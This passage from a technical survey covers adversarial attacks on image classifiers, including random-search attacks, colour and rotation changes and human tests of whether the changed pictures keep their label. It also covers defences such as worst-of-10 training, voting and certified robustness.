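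Random search can also work on pixel noise, with far more than 69 parameters, if it keeps improvements instead of drawing each attempt independently. If an attack had 100 on/off switches and the model failed only when all of them were in the harmful position, an independent draw would succeed with probability 2^(−100). But if each switch in the harmful position raises the loss a little, the attacker can flip one switch at random, keep the flip if the loss rises and undo it if not. From a random start, about 50 switches are in the wrong position, and correcting them all takes about 450 flips on average.

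*Square Attack* applies this idea to noise with an L∞ limit ε. Andriushchenko and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, randomly add or subtract ε for red, green and blue.
2. Choose a square at a random position.
3. For each of the three colours, choose at random whether to add or subtract ε throughout the square.
4. Query the model. Keep the new square if the margin falls, and otherwise restore the old noise.
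5. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the model makes an error or the queries run out.

On an image 224 pixels wide, the squares start about 50 pixels wide. Their area halves after 10, 50 and 200 queries, and several more times later. The attack makes quick progress with large squares at first, then uses small ones for the final adjustments.

Andriushchenko and colleagues varied the change made at each step to find out how much the squares helped. They attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. All versions of the attack began with stripes.

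| Change at each step | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels, separate random signs | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels, one sign per colour | 339 | 53 |
| Square, separate random signs | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle, one sign per colour | 93 | 16 |
| Square, one sign per colour | 73 | 11 |

Every version of the attack fooled the network on all the pictures it had originally classified correctly, even though each picture has 150,528 values. Keeping only the random changes that helped was therefore enough to succeed here, and changing squares was more than five times as fast as changing scattered pixels with separate signs.

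Square changes suit attacks on convolutional networks, whose first layer processes the picture in small square patches. Suppose these patches are 3 pixels wide and the attacker may change 36 pixels. A 6-by-6 square contains 16 complete patches, a 4-by-9 rectangle contains 14, and a 2-by-18 strip contains none, so the square gives the attacker full control over the most patches.

The stripes alone can fool a network. On VGG-16, the median number of queries was one, so the first random pattern worked on at least half of the pictures. Uniformly drawn noise is only one way to sample a space with 150,528 values, and a better choice of random pattern can give a much larger p.

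### Changing only a few pixels

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to attacks that may change only a few pixels but can give them any colour. It starts with randomly chosen pixels in extreme colours, such as pure red or white. At each step it restores some of them, changes others instead, and keeps the new set if the margin falls. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on.

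An attacker who changes 50 of a picture's 50,176 pixels has about 10^170 possible sets to choose from, even before choosing the colours. Yet within 10,000 queries, Sparse-RS left a VGG-16 network wrong on 98.2% of ImageNet pictures. The better of two gradient attacks with white-box access reached 87.0%. Gradients are a poor guide here because the attacker must either change a pixel or leave it alone. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled the network on every picture it had originally got right, using 171 queries on average.

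Croce and colleagues explained part of this success with a simpler model that adds up a weight for each of D on-or-off features. The attacker may flip k features and wants those that lower the score most. Suppose the attacker will accept any k features from the m most harmful. If the search swaps one feature at a time, they proved that the expected number of queries is less than

(D − k) k (ln k + 2) / (m − k).

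Suppose a linear model has D = 150,528 input features and an attacker uses random search to find k = 50 harmful ones. If any 50 of the 5,050 most harmful features will do, the search takes fewer than 8,900 queries on average. Finding exactly the 50 most harmful would take it about 12 million queries, by a more precise formula, while measuring every weight separately would take about 150,000. Random search is efficient here only because the attacker doesn't need the best answer. Real networks aren't linear, though the linear approximation can hold for small changes.

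Random search also needs more queries when the attack is targeted, meaning that it must produce a particular wrong label. In another version of the attack, a small patch could go anywhere in the picture and contain any colours. An untargeted patch 20 pixels wide fooled the VGG-16 network on 87.8% of pictures and took 2,160 queries on average. A targeted patch succeeded on only 72.7%, even though it was 40 pixels wide and took 22,912 queries on average.

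### Choosing a search

An attacker or evaluator seldom knows p or the number of relevant parameters beforehand. They can find out with a first batch of independent draws, which takes little computation and may already contain an error. If none of 1,000 draws causes an error, p is probably below 0.3%, and a search that uses earlier results becomes more attractive, though such searches usually need the model's scores. The limits in the table are rough. "Smooth" means that small changes in the parameters usually cause small changes in the loss.

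| Adversarial fraction p | Relevant parameters | Smoothness | Goal | Suitable search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30% | Any number | Any | Any error | Up to about ten independent draws |
| 0.3% to 30% | Often one to three | Any | Any error | Up to about 1,000 independent draws |
| Below 0.3% | Four to about 100 | Smooth | Any error | CMA-ES or a similar search, with restarts |
| Below 0.3% | Four to about 100 | Abrupt | Any error | About 3/p independent draws if affordable; otherwise smoother parameters |
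| Tiny for uniform noise | Thousands of pixel values | Small changes gradually lower the margin | Any error | Structured random changes, keeping improvements |
| Any | One to three | Any | Largest error | A fine grid or thousands of draws |
| Any | Four to about 100 | Smooth | Largest error | Several different guided searches, checked against random draws |
| Any | Four or more | Abrupt | Largest error | No reliable method; try harmful settings found on other models |

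## Whether people still see the same object

A picture that changes a model's prediction counts as an adversarial example only if people would still give it the original label. A query shows whether the prediction has changed, but most of the searches described so far include no test of whether people would change their label too. Those searches therefore can't distinguish a model's mistake from a real change in what the picture shows.

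### Wider ranges and invalid pictures

Widening the attack space keeps every setting that already fooled the model and adds settings that change the image more. People are more likely to disagree with the original label after these stronger changes.

In the earlier example, a model gets a picture wrong at 12 of the 60 degrees between −30 and 30, so p = 0.2. Suppose people keep the original label at all 12. If allowing any angle in the full circle adds 168 degrees at which the model changes its answer, but people also see something different or can't decide, the adversarial fraction p rises to 180/360, or 50%. The valid errors still cover only 12 degrees, which is now 3.3% of the range. The table shows the results of ten draws.

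| Range | Any error | Valid error, if the search rejects invalid ones and continues |
|---|---|---|
| −30 to 30 degrees | 89% | 89% |
| Full circle | 99.9% | 29% |

If p is the fraction of draws that fool the model and q is the fraction that fool it and keep the label, the first error is valid with probability q/p, here only 7%. Counting every error therefore overstates the attack's success. Stopping at the first error and discarding it if it is invalid understates the attack's success, because further draws might have found a valid error.

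Keeping the draw with the highest loss can make the problem worse. A good model gives the original label a very low probability when the picture no longer shows the original object, so invalid pictures may well have the highest loss.

The same conflict arises in attacks on face recognition that alter a person's apparent age, pose or expression. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) limits the size of such edits with a single number, which has to be large enough for the attack to work but small enough for people to recognise the same person.

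### Three standards

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that researchers should base an attacker's limits on realistic threats. Three of the limits they describe correspond roughly to the standards that researchers apply to changed pictures:

- Invisible change: people can't tell the changed picture from the original.
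- Unmodified look: the picture looks genuine to someone who sees it on its own.
- Clear label: people still see the original content, even if the change is obvious.

The right standard depends on the attacker's aim. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a boxing match and wants to evade software that detects copyrighted video. Viewers don't mind cropping or a strange border, so the match only has to stay recognisable. Someone who hides a voice-assistant command in an advertisement may need listeners to suspect nothing.

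A picture can meet one standard and fail another. The blue banana mentioned earlier is clearly a banana but looks modified. A handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a genuine digit, but people read it as a 9.

Researchers test these standards with different questions. To test whether changes are invisible, they can show people pairs of pictures, as in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which covers smooth displacements and recolouring at three strengths each. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) asked five people whether two pictures showed the "same item". They were told to ignore added or missing accessories but to answer "no" if the object was badly distorted.

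*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) tested the label directly by having three people choose the main subject of each of 5,400 attack pictures from four categories, one of which was the attacker's target. They chose the original category between 99.74% and 99.93% of the time. The test was fairly easy, though, because it offered only four answers and no "unsure" option. In the bird-or-bicycle contest, a single unsure judge would have disqualified a picture.

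A change can be obvious without altering the label. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports how people judged pictures with gradual changes, such as added snow or a cartoon style. They could clearly identify the change in 24% of pictures at a strength of 1.0 and in 84% at 2.5, but they judged that only 3 of 300 randomly chosen pictures no longer showed the right class.

### Limits on the search

The simplest safeguard is to fix narrow ranges in advance, as Engstrom and colleagues did for rotations and shifts. Fixed ranges make an attack easy to repeat, but the same range may not suit every task. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) treats a 30-degree rotation as harmless for most questions about a picture, but not for questions about spatial relations, because turning the picture can change whether one object is above or beside another.

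Another approach is to minimise one parameter, as Hosseini and Poovendran did with the saturation shift. In their example, the object is recognisable at every shift, so minimising the shift mainly helps the picture look unmodified. It does not limit the change in hue.

Shamsabadi and colleagues' ColorFool attack restricts colours by region instead. They based the permitted colours for vegetation, water and sky on the colours people recommend for objects in greyscale pictures. This protection fails if the segmentation network mistakes a face for a wall, and it doesn't cover other objects with a characteristic colour, such as a fire engine.

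Volpi and Murino's search does not enforce an unchanged label. They relied on choosing mild edits and left the problem to future work. Mild edits can add up, so this is not a complete solution. If one edit raises the contrast by half, applying it five times multiplies the contrast by 1.5^5, or about 7.6.

Human judges can also take part in the search. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, people picked the candidates closest to the original picture, and the search used their choices to produce the next batch. In a test, 20 participants made judgements that were consistent with each other but differed from a ranking by L1 distance. Judging every candidate would be far too slow for a large random search, since 1,000 draws for each of 10,000 pictures would require ten million judgements. Showing people only the pictures that fool the model would take much less work.

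### SCOOTER's test of six attacks

Fazlija and colleagues developed the SCOOTER framework because earlier studies of unrestricted attacks had often used automatic quality scores or poorly controlled human tests. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to report fluent English and no colour blindness, then pass two tests:

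1. They identified the digit, if any, in five colour-blindness images. One mistake disqualified them.
2. They picked the modified picture from each of six pairs and needed at least five correct answers.

The main study also contained six attention checks, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two. For the hue and saturation attack, they invited 128 people and kept the ratings of 74. Seventeen failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension test, 5 failed the attention checks, and the other 16 dropped out or had technical problems.

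Each participant rated 50 ordinary ImageNet photographs and 50 attack pictures, one at a time and in random order, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to 2 ("definitely real"). Under the instructions, filters and unusual colours counted as modifications.

All the attack pictures had fooled a ResNet-50 network that other researchers had trained against norm-bounded noise. Besides the hue and saturation attack, Fazlija and colleagues tested two newer colour attacks. cAdv recolours a picture with a colourisation network, and Natural Color Fool gives each region colours drawn from real scenes. The other three attacks, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise.

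| Attack | Type | Participants | Success against the network | Rating of attack pictures | Rating of real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation | Colour | 74 | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Colour | 61 | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 61 | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 50 | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
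| AdvPP | Diffusion | 50 | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 50 | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Fazlija and colleagues treated a gap of up to 0.2 as too small to matter. Even AdvPP's gap was more than five times that, so none of the attacks produced pictures that passed as real photographs. But participants knew some pictures were fakes and were looking for them, so a casual viewer might notice less.

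The hue and saturation attack is the simplest of the six, yet its pictures received an average rating of −1.06, second only to AdvPP's. That rating still means "probably modified". The attack's success rate was 14.2%, far below the 88.9% that Shamsabadi and colleagues measured on ImageNet with their own version. They attacked an ordinary ResNet50, whereas Fazlija and colleagues used a more resistant network and photographs that it classified correctly with high confidence.

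The resistant network may also have made the attack pictures look worse. The attack widens its saturation range with each draw, so a picture that needs hundreds of draws to fool the model tends to have a larger saturation shift. This would fit the greyish colours that Fazlija and colleagues noticed. Against a weaker network, the same attack might stop earlier and produce more natural pictures.

SCOOTER measures only whether pictures look unmodified. Participants did not compare each attack picture with its original, so their ratings don't show whether the change was invisible. They did not name the object either, so the ratings don't show whether the label was clear, although Fazlija and colleagues include an unchanged label in their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example. ACA, for example, had the second-smallest gap, even though its pictures only vaguely resembled the originals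 and usually showed the main object in an abstract way.

Automatic scores were a poor substitute for the participants' ratings. A combined ranking from eight measures of image quality and variety put Natural Color Fool first, although people rated its pictures lowest. GPT-4o's ratings matched people's more often, but they averaged 0.50 for AdvPP's pictures, which is on the "real" side of the scale.

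### The dispute over natural appearance

Hosseini and Poovendran complained that the rotated pictures in earlier attacks may look unnatural because of their black borders and tilted objects. The borders are easy to avoid, for instance with the mirrored edges that Engstrom and colleagues tested. The objects remain tilted, but holding a camera at an angle has the same effect in an unedited photograph.

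Hosseini and Poovendran described their colour-shifted pictures as smooth and natural-looking. Shamsabadi and colleagues later argued that even small changes in hue and saturation can cause obvious distortions, because the attack ignores what the picture shows and often produces unnatural colours.

The SCOOTER ratings support this criticism, at least for pictures that fool a resistant network, but they don't show that restricting colours by region solves the problem. Fazlija and colleagues did not test ColorFool, and Natural Color Fool, which also tries to choose realistic colours for each region, had the largest gap of all six attacks. Shamsabadi and colleagues collected no human ratings of their own pictures.

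Neither complaint shows that people would misidentify the objects. Unnatural colours are a serious flaw if the attacker has to avoid suspicion, but they matter much less to a developer who wants to know whether a model can recognise a dog of any colour.

### Ripe and unripe fruit

A hue shift can change the correct label when colour helps define the class. A ripe tomato has a hue near 0 (red), and an unripe one has a hue near 1/3 (green). Shifting a ripe tomato's hue by 1/3 can therefore change its correct label if the classes are "ripe tomato" and "unripe tomato", but not if the label is just "tomato".

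Suppose people call a tomato unripe when its hue is between 0.2 and 0.4. A random hue shift moves a red tomato into that range 20% of the time. A perfect classifier would answer "unripe", and the search would record a success. Within ten draws, the attack would appear to fool the classifier 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). Many other draws would produce blue or purple tomatoes, for which neither "ripe" nor "unripe" is clearly right.

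Making the colours more natural can make this problem worse. A shift of 1/3 applied to the whole picture also turns the green leaves blue, so the viewer can tell that the colours are wrong. An attack that recolours only the fruit keeps the leaves green and produces a convincing picture of an unripe tomato, for which the original label is wrong.

The CIFAR-10 results of Hosseini and Poovendran largely avoid this problem, because colour doesn't define any of the ten classes, which include aeroplanes, cats and ships. Colour doesn't define digits either, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows a house number that remains a "six" in many hues. A few ImageNet classes do depend on colour, such as the Granny Smith, a green apple.

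### A 6 that turns into a 9

For digits, the risk is that rotation changes which digit people see. At 180 degrees, cos φ = −1 and sin φ = 0, so every point (u, v) moves to (−u, −v). The loop at the bottom of a 6 moves to the top, and the digit becomes a 9.

A 6 changes gradually into a 9 as it rotates. If the loop starts directly below the centre, a rotation by φ multiplies its vertical distance from the centre by cos φ. At 30 degrees, the loop is still 87% as far below the centre as before, so the digit is a tilted 6. At 90 degrees, the loop is level with the centre and the label is unclear. Beyond that, the digit looks more and more like a 9.

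Suppose an attacker can rotate a 6 by any angle, and people read it as a 9 whenever it is within 45 degrees of upside down. A quarter of all random draws then change the correct label. Ten draws have a 94% chance of including at least one such rotation, which would make a perfect classifier seem to fail. If the attacker keeps the draw with the highest loss, the result will probably be a very clear 9.

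A limit of 30 degrees avoids this, but it is stricter than necessary for some digits. A 0 or an 8 still reads the same after half a turn, so an evaluator could also allow angles near 180 degrees for those digits. Alternatively, the evaluator could ask people to label the rotated picture, then compare the model's answer with their label.

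## Training and testing defences against sampled transformations

A developer can use the attacker's method during training by sampling rotations or hue shifts and teaching the network to classify the transformed images correctly. This makes networks much harder to fool with the same kind of change. The measured improvement depends on how the developer chooses the training examples and how thoroughly they test the network afterwards.

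### One random draw or the worst of ten

Engstrom and colleagues compared two ways of training against rotations and shifts. Data augmentation, the simpler method, applies one random draw from the attack space to a training picture each time the network trains on it. Worst-of-10 training runs the worst-of-k attack with ten draws on each training picture, then trains the network on the version the attack keeps.

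Ordinary training runs the network forwards once and backwards once per picture, while worst-of-10 training runs it forwards ten times and backwards once. If a forward pass and a backward pass take the same time, worst-of-10 training takes roughly six times as long as ordinary training, and searching the full grid of 775 transformations at every step would take almost 400 times as long.

The table shows the accuracy of networks trained on rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about a tenth of the picture.

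| Test set | Training | Unchanged pictures | One random draw | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.62% | 60.93% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Augmentation | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10 | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet | Augmentation | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| ImageNet | Worst-of-10 | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

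Augmentation helped a lot on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it raised grid accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on unchanged pictures by ten points. Worst-of-10 training raised ImageNet grid accuracy by 21 points without that loss. On CIFAR-10, the two defences have almost the same accuracy after one random draw but differ by ten points on the grid.

Training on a wider range of transformations than the attacker may use had mixed results. With rotations of up to 40 degrees and slightly larger translations, worst-of-10 training raised accuracy against grid search to 71.15% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it to 50.23% on ImageNet.

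### Voting over random transformations

Voting can protect a network without retraining it. The defender makes several copies of each input picture, rotates each copy by a random angle of up to 15 degrees and shifts it by up to 5% of the picture's size. The network classifies every copy, and the defender returns the most common label.

Voting works best when failures are scattered. Suppose a network misclassifies a picture only at rotations between 17 and 19 degrees, and the attacker rotates it by 18 degrees. The copies then have angles between 3 and 33 degrees, so only about 7% of them fall in that range and the majority vote is almost certainly right. If the network fails everywhere between 8 and 28 degrees, it misclassifies two thirds of the copies and the vote will probably be wrong.

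The next table gives the grid accuracy of trained networks with and without voting.

| Test set | Training | Single answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Augmentation | 58.90% | 69.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10 | 69.17% | 77.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10, wider range | 71.15% | 81.52% |
| ImageNet | Augmentation | 32.90% | 44.46% |
| ImageNet | Worst-of-10 | 52.76% | 56.45% |

Voting helped the standard CIFAR-10 network much less. It raised grid accuracy only to 7.85% and cut accuracy on unchanged pictures from 92.62% to 80.37%. On the standard MNIST network, it lowered grid accuracy from 26.02% to 18.80%. One possible reason is that when the attacker has already rotated a picture by 30 degrees, the extra rotation from voting can bring the total to as much as 45 degrees.

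Voting also makes the answer random, so an attacker may succeed by sending the same picture again. If the vote is wrong 1% of the time, independently, at each grid point, a search over all 775 points finds at least one error 99.96% of the time. Evaluators should therefore report the number of queries and repeat any successful query to measure how often the picture is misclassified.

### Training on colour changes

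Hosseini and Poovendran retrained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 pictures and copies of them with randomly shifted hue and saturation. Its accuracy under their 1,000-draw attack rose from 5.7% to 69.1%, while its accuracy on unchanged pictures fell from 93.6% to 89.9%. The attack still fooled the retrained network on about 23% of the pictures it classified correctly when they were unchanged. They cautioned that the network was probably still vulnerable to other kinds of change, because it may not have learned to rely on more meaningful features.

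Volpi and Murino trained networks on harmful chains of edits instead of single random changes. For handwritten digits, their method works as follows:

1. Start a list of chains that contains only "no change".
2. Train the network for 10,000 steps, editing each picture with a random chain from the list.
3. Try 100 random chains on 1,000 training pictures, and add the one that lowers accuracy most to the list.
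4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list has 100 new chains, then finish training.

Another version uses the genetic algorithm to find the chains in step 3. The table compares both versions with standard training and with training on plain random chains. Each figure is the model's accuracy under the most harmful chain that a search found after training.

| Training | MNIST, random search | MNIST, genetic algorithm | CIFAR-10, random search | CIFAR-10, genetic algorithm |
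|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.0% | 12.2% | 72.4% | 56.5% |
| Random chains | 94.1% | 92.7% | 89.9% | 86.2% |
| Chains from random search | 97.7% | 97.9% | 90.4% | 86.7% |
| Chains from the genetic algorithm | 97.9% | 97.7% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

Plain random chains account for most of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, random search, which chose the worst of 100 random chains, added only about half a point more, while chains from the genetic algorithm added five points in the harder test. These figures are averages over three training runs, and the random search results varied considerably between runs.

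The digit networks also became more accurate on photographed house numbers, which were not in the training data. Accuracy was 36.5% after standard training, 39.5% after training on random chains and 48.9% after training on chains from the genetic algorithm. Training on harmful edits can therefore help with some other changes too, although the networks still misclassified more than half of the house numbers.

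### Known and unknown objects

A network can learn to recognise particular objects in strange poses without learning to recognise unfamiliar objects in such poses. Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet together with 1,300 misclassified renders of each of their 30 objects. They then tested it on new random poses of those objects and of seven others from the same classes.

| Objects | Error rate before | Error rate after |
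|---|---|---|
| 30 objects used in training | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Seven new objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |

If they had tested only new poses of the 30 known objects, the defence would have seemed to work. They suggested that the network might have used the plain grey background to separate the renders from photographs, and then told the 30 objects apart by features other than their shape. Training on many more objects might help, but high-quality 3D models were expensive to collect.

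### Penalising a change of answer

Worst-of-10 training penalises wrong answers on transformed pictures. Yang and colleagues also penalised differences between the network's outputs on the original and transformed pictures. For a picture x with correct label y, their training minimises

loss(f(x'), y) + λ D(f(x'), f(x)), with x' = T(x; θ),

where f gives the network's probabilities and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the version that did best with worst-of-10 training, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

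D(q, r) = the sum over all labels i of qᵢ ln(qᵢ / rᵢ).

Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 on the original picture, but 0.6 and 0.4 after a rotation. The predicted label is still correct, but the penalty is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. It would have been zero if the probabilities had stayed the same.

On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised grid accuracy from 71.17% to 77.47% with worst-of-10 training, and from 58.29% to 73.22% when training used one random draw per picture. One draw with the penalty therefore gave higher accuracy than ten draws without it and took much less computation. Increasing the draws from ten to 20 added less than a percentage point in two comparisons. The penalty's gains may be slightly overstated because Yang and colleagues chose λ by its grid accuracy on the test pictures, although a wide range of values worked well.

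They also proved that this kind of robustness need not reduce accuracy on unchanged pictures, given unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. If every version of a picture has the same correct label, the best answer for one version is also the best for the others, so giving them all that answer loses no accuracy. In their experiments, worst-of-10 training with the penalty raised accuracy on unchanged house numbers from 95.48% with standard training to 96.13%, but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 92.11% to 90.41%.

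Networks with special designs still needed such training. A network built to handle quarter turns and mirror images had only 16.85% grid accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding random rotations to its training raised this to 71.64%, still below the accuracy of the ordinary network with the penalty.

Another defence uses a second network to estimate the rotation and shift, then undoes them. Yang and colleagues reached 83% to 84% grid accuracy this way, but they subtracted the estimate from the attacker's parameters and then transformed the original picture. A real defender has neither the parameters nor the original. When the researchers instead reversed the estimated transformation on the attacked picture, which cropped it a second time, accuracy was 43% to 45%.

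### Guided search during training

Random draws seldom find the worst cases in a larger attack space. Nugent and Deng therefore used CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that moves its draws towards harmful settings, to choose training scenes. Their method, Simple-PAT, repeats these steps:

1. Draw 32 scenes uniformly from the attack space, and 14 from each of 16 separate CMA-ES searches, for a batch of 256.
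2. Run the network on the whole batch and measure its errors.
3. Use the errors to update the searches, and train the network on all 256 scenes.
4. From time to time, restart the searches that find only small errors or have moved too close to another search.

Worst-of-10 training discards nine of every ten pictures it evaluates, but Simple-PAT trains on all of them, so the search adds little computation.

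The table compares Simple-PAT with training on uniform draws and with training only on the hardest 5% of each uniform batch. It gives the largest errors that Nugent and Deng found with their six search methods, including errors on scenes found for other networks.

| Task | Parameters | Uniform draws | Hardest 5% of uniform draws | Simple-PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair in a simple room | 13 | 4.78 | 3.72 | 2.16 |
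| Wavy surface | 25 | 43.4° | 38.4° | 27° |
| Person's joints | 49 | 742 mm | 691 mm | 389 mm |
| Chairs in a full room | 69 | 2.50 | 2.49 | 0.87 |

Simple-PAT cut the largest error by a geometric mean factor of 2.11 across the four tasks, compared with uniform training. Selecting the hardest uniform draws helped much less, probably because few of them came from the most harmful regions. On the wavy surface, Simple-PAT sampled its most-visited 1% of regions about 40 times as often as uniform training would have. But typical errors grew, with the median joint error rising from 16 to 27 mm.

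The training was also unstable. In four of five runs on the wavy surface, the largest error was between 19.1 and 28.3 degrees, but in the fifth it was 44.3 degrees, no better than uniform training. When Nugent and Deng repeated the experiment with 15 runs, two had errors above 40 degrees. The scenes that caused these errors produced an average error of 15.7 degrees in the other networks, so each failed run had missed a weakness specific to its own network.

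An earlier attempt to use CMA-ES in training went much worse. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* used a separate search for each handwritten digit, with six parameters and two updates per training step. Two of the four versions ended with 9.8% accuracy on unchanged digits, about the same as guessing. The paper suggests that two updates were probably too few for the search to learn a useful direction.

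### Testing with a stronger search

A defence can make errors rare without removing them. Suppose training lowers p, the fraction of transformations that fool the network, from 20% to 1% for every picture. Accuracy against an attacker who tries ten random transformations then rises from 11% to 90%, but an attacker who tries 1,000 still fools the network on almost every picture.

*Affine-Invariant Robust Training* reports results for a digit network trained on the worst of ten random draws of shifts, rotation, shearing and stretching. The network's accuracy was 75.91% against ten new draws but 39.58% against 100, so the ten-draw test had mostly measured resistance to the search used in training.

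The same problem affects networks trained on single random draws. Engstrom and colleagues' augmented CIFAR-10 network had 79.92% accuracy under the worst-of-10 attack but 58.92% under grid search. Their gradient attack was even more misleading, because the augmented ImageNet network had 66.05% accuracy under it, slightly more than on unchanged pictures, but 32.90% under grid search.

The grid of 775 points seems to be a reasonably strong test for three parameters. Yang and colleagues compared it with a grid of 7,500 points on several defended networks. The finer grid lowered the accuracy of a worst-of-10 network on CIFAR-10 from 70.35% to 68.28%, and that of a network trained with a penalty from 75.89% to 74.58%.

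With more parameters, evaluators need a larger budget and different search methods. In the simple room, CMA-ES failed to break the networks trained with Simple-PAT. These networks resisted moderate attacks well, but their largest error rose sharply under TuRBO and the genetic algorithm.

### Proving that no setting fools the model

No number of failed draws proves that a network is safe. Even 1,000 failures are consistent with a probability p of about 0.3% that a draw succeeds. Certification tries to prove that the network gives the right label at every setting in a range, including those between grid points.

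For norm-bounded noise, each pixel stays within ε of its original value. A rotation changes all the pixels together, and each pixel's value follows its own irregular curve as the angle varies. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) calls certification for such changes "intrinsically a much harder problem".

A method called DeepG encloses each pixel's curve between two straight lines. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe its three steps:

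1. Sample several angles and find a line that lies just below the pixel's value at all of them, and another just above.
2. Calculate a limit on how fast the gap between the curve and each line can change.
3. Use this limit to move the lines outwards until they enclose the curve at every angle.

Suppose the lower line is 0.40 + 0.05φ for angles φ between 0 and 2 degrees, and the gap between the curve and this line can change by at most 0.1 per degree. DeepG divides the range into small pieces. In a piece 0.2 degrees wide, every angle is within 0.1 degrees of the middle. If the gap in the middle is 0.004, it is at least 0.004 − 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.006 everywhere in the piece. If no other piece gives a lower result, lowering the line by 0.006 makes it a valid lower limit for the whole range. DeepG can tighten this limit by dividing the worst piece again.

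A verifier, a program that carries such limits through the network's calculations, then finds the lowest possible score of the correct label, l_c, and the highest possible score of every other label i, uᵢ. If l_c is greater than every uᵢ, no angle in the range can fool the network. The same numbers also limit the cross-entropy loss over the range:

loss ≤ ln(1 + the sum over all wrong labels i of e^(uᵢ − l_c)).

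If the scores overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the network may make an error or the limits may be too loose. Dividing the angle range into smaller parts and certifying each one gives tighter limits, but the number of proofs grows quickly with more parameters. With 100 parts per parameter, a rotation needs 100 proofs and a rotation with two shifts needs a million.

Other methods balance tightness and speed differently. Semantify-NN computes limits for each operation in a rotation separately, such as the sine, the cosine and the interpolation. This is fast, but the errors add up and the limits are often loose. Super-DeepG, by Cohen and colleagues, keeps DeepG's approach but replaces its step-by-step calculations with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate in parallel. It ran up to 526 times as fast as DeepG with equivalent precision. They developed it to check networks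 that detect runways as an aircraft lands.

*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) uses an image-generating network to represent the transformed pictures. On 100 handwritten digits, this method gave pixel ranges about 40% narrower than DeepG's and took 0.2 seconds per picture, compared with 2 seconds for DeepG. Generating 1,000 random samples took 0.05 seconds, but samples can't prove that no error exists.

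Certification can also help an attacker. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses DeepG to prove that adversarial examples keep fooling the network throughout a range of transformations. If such a range fills 2% of the attack space, the probability p that a random sample from that space fools the network is at least 2%.

*TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing) uses voting to certify a classifier's prediction against transformations such as rotation. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, and the classifier's labels for those copies count as votes. If one label wins by a large enough margin, no change below a certain L2 size can alter the result. For rotations, the method checks angles so close together that the picture at any angle in between differs from a checked one by less than that size. The guarantee holds with high probability because the votes are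 random samples.

*TSS* (2020) reports a certified accuracy of 63.6% on CIFAR-10 for rotations of up to 30 degrees, compared with 49.37% for the best earlier method. Engstrom and colleagues' worst-of-10 network had 81.82% accuracy under a grid of rotations over the same range. For a single network, the true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified and attacked figures, because certification can fail for images that are robust and an attack can miss errors. The 63.6% and 81.82% figures come from different networks, so the 18-point gap reflects both the looseness of the proof and differences between the networks.
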